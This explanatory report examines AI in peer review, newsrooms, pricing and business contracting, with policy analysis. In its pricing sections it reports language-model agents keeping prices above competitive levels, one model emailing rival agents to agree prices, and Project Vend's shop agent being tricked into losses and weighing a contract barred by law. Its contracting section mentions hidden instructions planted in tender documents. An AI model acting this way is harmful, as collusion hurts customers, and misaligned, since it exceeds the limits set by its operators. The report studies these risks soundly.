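AAAI went further in 2026 and had AI write reviews. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report that each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in stages, ran code to test the mathematics, searched for earlier work and criticised its own draft. It wrote all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 a paper. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

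The organisers then asked authors and committee members to rate reviews on several criteria, from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. But respondents thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38 points, and to contain technical errors of their own, by 0.22. Among committee members, 47 per cent agreed the AI had raised a concern that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent agreed it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their evaluation.

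These figures are encouraging, but respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors returned only 575 responses about AI reviews. Every paper got an AI review, so the pilot can't show whether the reviews improved decisions.

ICML's trial did measure decisions. Among papers whose authors had accepted the looser policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 where they were. The conference accepted 27.0 per cent of the moved papers and 26.5 per cent of the others. Given the sample sizes, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about three percentage points. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7 per cent longer. In a sample of reviews, a program that detects AI-written text classified only about half of those under the ban as written by a person, compared with 37 per cent under the looser policy. The trial compared two policies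 rather than reviewing with and without AI, so it can't show what would happen if a model chose the papers.

### Sound papers and important ones

In explaining their rules for 2027, ICLR's organisers say that whether a paper's evidence supports its claims is mostly objective, though checking it can take a lot of work. They call the judgment of whether a finding is new and important "entirely subjective", because research communities define themselves by their shared taste in problems and solutions. On this view, people could delegate checking the evidence and still decide which papers to publish.

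Lu and colleagues tested whether a model could judge both the correctness and the importance of research. They had GPT-4o review 276 papers from American finance meetings held in 2024 and score them for correctness, clarity, originality and significance. Within two years, the three leading finance journals had published only 18 of the papers. The scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication in those journals, but those for originality and significance did not. Giving the model a guide that tells reviewers to attend to importance didn't help, and GPT-5's scores showed a similar pattern. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model can check whether research is right but not whether it matters.

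The second half of that conclusion is too strong, because the estimates rest on 18 published papers and are very imprecise. An increase of one standard deviation in GPT-5's significance score was associated with 48 per cent higher odds of publication, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 17 per cent lower to about 160 per cent higher. That range includes the estimate for its correctness score, which was associated with roughly double the odds. GPT-5 is also more than a year old.

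The study also treats the editors' choices as the right answer. If a model had recognised an important paper that all three journals rejected, the study would have counted that as an error. Economists have collected examples of classic papers that journals first turned down.

Agreement with human reviewers has the same weakness when used as a standard. An early study found that GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's by 31 per cent for papers from *Nature* journals and 39 per cent for ICLR papers, about as much as two people's comments overlapped with each other. In a 2026 study cited by Lu and colleagues, a model's scores were worse than human scores at predicting which papers ICLR accepted, as would be expected when the people making the decisions had read the human scores.

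A rejection for an error is much easier to contest than a rejection for lack of interest. If a model claims that a proof fails in a particular case, the author can show that it doesn't, and an editor can settle the matter by checking that step. An author who is told that the result isn't important enough has little to correct. This is a good reason to automate the two judgements differently, even if models turn out to be good at both.

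### Too many papers to read

Lu and colleagues report that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose by 42 per cent after ChatGPT came out. Its editors think papers written largely by AI account for almost all of that growth. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Volunteers moderate these submissions. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap while arXiv works out better practice.

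The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large group can take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap itself because it limits the science on the record to what volunteers have time for, even though researchers with AI tools can now get results in days.

That is a stronger objection to arXiv's cap than to selection by a conference. A website can host any number of papers and readers can ignore most of them, but a conference is meant to tell people which papers deserve their limited time. AI can write more papers without giving researchers more time to read them, so someone has to leave most of them out, however good they are.

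But people can't keep reading every submission closely. For ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or just over four each. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* puts ICLR's submissions at about 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. With the same number of reviewers and reviews per paper, each reviewer would have to write nearly 13. At four hours a review, that is more than 50 hours of unpaid work on top of their jobs.

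ICLR now limits authors to 20 papers each, and only one of those can be a paper with no author qualified to review. Such papers made up about a fifth of its 2026 submissions. Those that reached full review were about half as likely as others to be accepted, though many were excellent. For 2027, STOC limits authors to five papers each. It also publishes submissions with their authors' names, partly so that reviewers can give a paper to an AI model without breaching confidentiality. Reviewers must disclose how they used AI, and they must use it "to support, not replace, their judgment".

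STOC requires every paper to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. The organisers worry that AI lets people solve open problems they don't understand, and that these authors couldn't answer questions at the conference. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but require a visible human author to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

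The videos provide some evidence that authors understand their work, and they take reviewers little time. But an author can read out a script that AI wrote, and a nervous speaker who understands the proof may present it badly. Ten minutes of live questions would be a better test, at least for papers close to acceptance. The rules don't seem to have kept submissions down either. STOC lists 1,665 for 2027, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. If the 99 committee members split the videos evenly and watched each one once, every member would need about seven hours.

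People can probably keep making the final choice, but only if AI does more of the checking first. If software removed half of ICLR's 60,000 papers for serious errors, each reviewer would need to write about six reviews to cover the rest. The software would be rejecting 30,000 papers, so authors would need a quick way to show a person that the error wasn't there. Running the check before submission would avoid some of these rejections and appeals. STOC in 2026 and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, have offered authors AI feedback that reviewers never see.

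### Newsrooms

A newspaper editor also answers for what the paper prints, sometimes in court. The editor doesn't have to read every item before it is published. The Associated Press, for example, has published automated company earnings reports since 2014. Its journalists chose the data and designed the templates, and the software filled in the figures. That works because an earnings report needs little judgement about what happened or whether it matters.

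Generative AI can make up facts, so newsrooms have been stricter about it. The Associated Press told staff in its 2023 guidance to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material. The Guardian's policy that year required human oversight and a senior editor's permission before journalists could include significant AI-generated material.

An editor can approve an article without checking its facts. CNET, a technology website, published 77 AI-written articles on personal finance from late 2022 and said that its editors had reviewed them. After other journalists found mistakes, it corrected 41 of the articles. In 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list from an outside supplier in which most of the books didn't exist. A freelancer had used AI to write it, and nobody in the newsroom had approved it. A newsroom could test its own review by planting errors in a few drafts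 and counting how many its editors catch.

The EU's AI Act gives publishers a reason to have someone approve AI-generated text. Under Article 50(4), an organisation that publishes such text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

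The exemption makes sense if readers mainly need to know whether anyone takes responsibility for an article. But it doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. CNET could have argued that its finance articles qualified despite their errors, so readers can't infer much about accuracy from the absence of a label. As under Article 22 of the GDPR, there may be a temptation to have someone just skim the text. The temptation is weaker here because a publisher that uses the exemption claims responsibility for the article and can't easily blame the software later.

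### Consistency, novelty and trust

The best argument for letting AI choose papers is that people do it slowly and inconsistently. In 2014, the organisers of the conference now called NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. If they had chosen at random, each would have rejected only about three-quarters of the other's choices. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23 per cent, and each rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

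Reputation sways reviewers too. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 65 per cent of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance paper when the only name they saw was an unknown author's, compared with 23 per cent when it was a Nobel laureate's. Some models also favour famous authors, but an editor can remove the names before giving the paper to a model.

But some inconsistency may be useful. Researchers with an unusual paper can keep submitting it until they find a committee that likes it, but not if every journal uses the same model. This matters more for new ideas than for routine work, because a model trained on past reviews may favour papers like the ones past reviewers liked.

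The need for someone to be responsible for the scientific record is a weaker reason to have people choose which papers to publish. An editor can take responsibility for a paper that a model chose, and can decide years later whether to correct or retract it.

Researchers disagree about how far they would trust AI. In ICML's survey, 54 per cent supported a trial of fully automated, labelled reviews alongside human ones, and 30 per cent opposed it. Among reviewers who hadn't used AI and explained why, about one in eight opposed it however capable it became, because they thought authors deserve the judgement of their peers. This resembles the view that people are owed a human judge, and it has some force for a young researcher whose career depends on the result. But an overworked reviewer who barely reads the paper doesn't give the author much of a hearing either.

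### Testing who chooses better

NeurIPS has designed a randomised experiment for 2026 that compares reviewers working without AI, with an open-ended AI assistant and with a more structured one. Area chairs will assess the reviews without knowing how each reviewer worked. NeurIPS should learn whether AI improves reviews, but not whether AI would choose better papers.

To find that out, a conference could have its committee and a model choose separately from the same submissions. Suppose each chooses 2,500 papers out of 10,000, and they agree on 1,500. The conference accepts those, along with a random 500 of the 1,000 papers that only the committee chose and a random 500 of the 1,000 that only the model chose. Five years later, specialists who don't know which group of 500 a paper came from judge whether it proved important and whether it proved wrong. Publication itself attracts readers and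 citations, but both groups would have had that advantage. If 15 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other proved important, the conference would have a reasonable chance of detecting the difference.

Authors would have to agree to take part, and some might object to losing a place by lottery, although the NeurIPS experiments suggest that chance already plays a large part in which papers are accepted. The conference would also need to repeat the trial once authors knew a model was choosing, because they would start writing papers to suit the model's criteria.

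## Setting prices and choosing business partners

A company commits itself when it sets a price or signs a contract with a supplier, much as a journal puts its name to a paper it publishes. Some prices and partnerships can do serious harm to people outside the company. But if software sells milk below cost, the shop loses money and its customers are pleased, so the shop might reasonably think that nobody else should care whether a person approved the price.

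### Who loses from a bad price

A supermarket that charges everyone the same price takes most of the risk itself, because customers can compare its prices with another shop's and leave if they are too high.

Customers who don't know what others pay have no reason to complain when a company uses their personal data to set a price for them alone. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that New York's city council cited a whistleblower from a ride-hailing company who said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home.

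Software that responds to rivals' prices can harm everyone who buys a product. If every seller's software keeps prices high, shopping around doesn't help, even though each seller's price may look sensible on its own.

### How two sellers can keep prices high without agreeing

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could do this in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn.

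Suppose two sellers have costs of $1 per item and share 100 potential customers. In the model that Calvano and colleagues used, a product's appeal at price *p* is A(*p*) = e^((2 − *p*)/0.25), and the first seller's sales are

100 × A(*p*₁) / (A(*p*₁) + A(*p*₂) + 1),

where the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. This gives the following results for one round:

| Prices | First seller's sales | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
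|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 47 | $22.20 | $22.20 |
| Both charge $1.92 | 37 | $33.70 | $33.70 |
| First charges $1.66, second $1.92 | 62 | $41.00 | $20.20 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because neither seller can gain by moving away from it alone. At $1.92, their combined profit is about as high as it can be. The high price can survive without any agreement:

1. Both sellers charge $1.92, and the first cuts its price to $1.66. It earns $7.30 more that round.
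2. The second seller's software registers the lost sales and cuts its own price. Both prices soon fall to $1.47.
3. The first seller now earns $11.50 a round less than it did before the cut, so one round of the price war more than wipes out the gain.
4. When prices recover, the first seller's software has a record of what happened the last time it cut them, and leaves them alone.

A seller that cared little about the future would still cut its price. With a price war lasting one round, the cut would be profitable only if the seller valued a dollar in the next round at less than about 63 cents today. The high price hurts customers. Only 73 of the 100 buy anything, compared with 94 at the competitive price, and those who buy pay 31 per cent more.

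### Experiments with language models

Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next round. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was also software.

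The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set included repeated reminders not to undermine profitability, while the other included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets. With the first, profits came close to the most that two cooperating sellers could earn, although few managers would find an instruction to protect profits suspicious.

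To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars seems to be part of the reason. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical, patient AI agents kept prices high, and that differences between the agents weakened the effect. A recent closed-source model raised prices by 57 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Telling the agents not to collude brought prices down to between $1.03 and $1.05, which is close to cost and below the competitive level.

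But companies would have little reason to use the instruction, because in the example above, a price of $1.04 would leave each seller with about $2 a round instead of $22. They might therefore use it only under outside pressure, such as the threat of having to pay damages.

Real markets usually have more sellers, and their costs change. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that profit margins grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but the software could also have been better at estimating what customers would pay.

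### Whether a human approver would prevent it

A manager asked to approve the $1.92 price would see a healthy profit and no sign of wrongdoing, and refusing would cost the company money. Fish and colleagues also cite a study in which managers with strong cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut competitors and got into more price wars. Capable managers might therefore be the most likely to approve the price.

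The approver might not be breaking the law either. American competition law forbids agreements to fix prices, but generally not high prices that competitors set separately. Requiring a person to approve each price would therefore do little to stop this kind of collusion.

People could do more by supervising the software. Before using a pricing agent, a company could read the agent's instructions and test it against copies of itself and other models. Later, the company could check whether its prices fall when its costs do. A regulator would have to make these checks across several companies, because no one company can see the whole market. In a speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

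### RealPage

Competitors can align their prices more easily if they all use the same software. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the government alleged that RealPage used confidential data from competing landlords, such as newly signed leases, to make these recommendations. It also alleged that the software set a floor and a ceiling based on competitors' rents, and that it wouldn't recommend a rent below the floor but could recommend one above the ceiling.

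Landlords could accept the recommendations themselves or have the software accept them automatically. To make their choice more independent, the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) requires each landlord to set its own limits for automatic acceptance. It also bars RealPage from making recommendations harder to override or rewarding anyone for accepting them.

These terms would achieve little alone, since a landlord who is free to refuse a higher recommended rent might still accept it. The restrictions on data matter more. With narrow exceptions, RealPage can't use competitors' confidential data to recommend a rent. It can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. It also has to let recommendations fall as far below the floor as they can rise above the ceiling.

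A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The terms last for up to seven years, with a monitor for at least the first three. RealPage paid the government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Newsday. Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court approved settlements of that case in October. Several states are still pursuing their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

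The American Antitrust Institute's *Closing Costs* (Fisher, 2026) questions whether the federal terms will achieve their aims. A critic quoted by Common Dreams objects that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The experiments with language models support this worry, because the agents kept prices high without seeing competitors' confidential data.

A California law on shared pricing software took effect in January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more businesses use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it bans coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. The ban on coercion protects a landlord who wants to refuse a recommendation. But the law probably doesn't reach two sellers whose separate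 agents learn to avoid a price war, because the sellers have neither conspired nor coerced anyone.

### Personalised prices

Lawmakers have mostly responded to personalised prices by requiring disclosure or banning the use of personal data. New York State's disclosure law took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge rejected a challenge from retailers. It requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Businesses don't have to say which data the algorithm used or what other customers paid, so customers have little basis for contesting a price.

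The state legislature went further in June 2026 and voted to ban the practice, but not digital price tags (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). The governor had not signed the bill by mid-November. New York's city council passed its own ban on 12 November, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exceptions for genuine discounts. According to Smalley, Seattle, New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already have bans, and in October the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

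A company can also charge people different prices without using their data. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative published a study in which more than 400 volunteers checked grocery prices on Instacart, a delivery service. Some were shown prices up to 23 per cent higher than others were for the same item from the same shop. Instacart said the differences came from random price tests, not personal data, and it ended the tests later that month. A ban on using personal data wouldn't necessarily cover such tests, although customers who paid more were just as unaware of them.

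None of these laws requires a person to approve individual prices, and a ride-hailing company could hardly have someone approve every fare. But it could have a named manager decide whether battery level may affect fares. The manager would need to make that decision only once and would have to defend it in public.

### AI agents in charge of a shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, began Project Vend, a test in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

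Claudius lost money. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero that employees could get free from a nearby fridge. It offered Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. It didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15. Employees also talked it into selling tungsten cubes for what The Decoder calls "pennies on the dollar".

In the second phase, the business used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, better tools and more locations, and became profitable. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to control discounts, but the executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. One might expect this from an approver built on the same model as the agent it supervises. Claudius also considered a contract to buy onions in the future at a fixed price, without accounting for the 1958 American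 law that bans trading in onion futures. Anthropic concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was still wide.

When The Wall Street Journal tried a version in its newsroom in December 2025, reporters used forged board documents and other tricks to get prices cut to zero. The agent gave away a PlayStation 5 and lost more than $1,000. In early 2026, Andon Labs reported that in a simulated market, Claude Opus 4.6 had emailed competing agents and persuaded them to agree on prices. Such an agreement between human sellers would normally be illegal.

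A rule against selling below cost would have stopped the cheap tungsten cube sales without any human review. It wouldn't have stopped the onion contract or the price agreement, because those could have been profitable. Newer models may be harder to fool, so a company should try such tricks on the model it plans to use.

### Who can commit a company

Lawyers distinguish between the authority a company gives someone and the authority that person appears to have. A purchasing manager may have orders not to spend more than $10,000. But if the company lets suppliers believe that the manager can sign larger contracts, it may have to honour a $50,000 contract that the manager signs.

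Software isn't a legal person, but a company that lets it negotiate can be bound by what it agrees to. Most American states have adopted a law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot told a customer. A company that wants only a named person to approve large contracts therefore needs to tell its suppliers, as well as set that limit in its software.

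Before signing, a company should also do due diligence by checking who owns the other business, whether it can deliver, and whether it is subject to sanctions or has a record of fraud. Software can search many more records than a person can, but it may confuse two companies with similar names. Someone who phones a former customer may learn something that isn't in any record.

A human approver may have a conflict of interest, such as a brother who works for the supplier. Software poses similar risks because its developer may sell a competing product, and a bidder can hide instructions to the model in a tender document. Companies already limit such risks by having one employee choose a supplier and another approve the payment. They can divide these tasks between software systems in the same way, preferably using different models.

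### Dropping a seller or an advertiser

When a company chooses between two suppliers, the decision mainly binds the company itself, and the rejected supplier can usually look for other customers. Dropping a business that depends on the company is more like dismissing a worker. A seller that gets nearly all its orders through one online marketplace may not survive losing its account, so it has a much stronger claim to an explanation and an appeal than a rejected supplier does.

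Platforms often partly automate these decisions. Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* explains that its AI removes some advertisements that break the rules and sends people the cases that need more context. Google also considers an advertiser's past violations. This division of labour is sensible, but the advertiser still depends on software to refer its case to a person.

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation (2019/1150) has protected business users of online marketplaces, app stores and similar services since July 2020. A platform that restricts or suspends a business has to give it reasons, citing specific facts, by the time the decision takes effect. The platform normally has to give 30 days' notice before ending the service completely, unless, for example, the business has repeatedly broken the platform's terms.

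All platforms except small ones must also run a free complaints system, consider each complaint properly and reply individually. They must name mediators who can help settle disputes. The Regulation doesn't require a person to decide complaints. It also excludes many online advertising services, so it gives advertisers less protection than marketplace sellers.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed repealing the Regulation because newer platform laws cover many of the same issues. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (February 2026) still listed it for repeal. The Regulation remains in force in December 2026 because Parliament and the Council haven't agreed on the package.

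The overlap is partial. The Digital Services Act entitles a seller to reasons and a way to complain when a platform claims the seller's content broke the law or the platform's rules. If a marketplace drops a seller because the product category isn't profitable, the seller may need the older Regulation to get notice and reasons. Some self-employed platform workers may also depend on that Regulation for a review. Lawmakers should keep these protections or move them into another law before repealing the Regulation.

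### Spending limits or a named approver

For routine purchases, spending limits and audits may well be enough. Suppose an agent places 200 orders a week, worth $500 each, and 2 per cent of them are complete losses, so the company loses $2,000 a week. A person who spent ten minutes checking each order would need about 33 hours, which would cost roughly $1,700 at $50 an hour. If that person caught 70 per cent of the bad orders, the company would save $1,400, less than it spent on the checks.

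A company would do better to cap an agent's total spending as well as the price of each order. Otherwise, an agent with a $500 limit per order could split a large purchase into many small ones and commit $100,000 in a week. The company could also audit a random sample of orders and stop the agent automatically if losses rise.

The calculation changes for a single contract worth $500,000. Ten hours of review would cost $500, which is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing the whole amount by more than 0.1 percentage points. A contract can also be dangerous even if it costs little at first. It might give a supplier exclusive rights for ten years, or make the company pay for somebody else's mistakes. A spending limit wouldn't flag either term, so the company should require approval for certain kinds of commitment, whatever the contract costs.

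A named approver also gives the other side someone to question, and gives the company someone who has to explain why it accepted the risk. The approver needs enough time to review the deal and real authority to refuse it. The company can test the review by occasionally adding a bad clause to a draft and checking whether the approver finds it before anyone signs.
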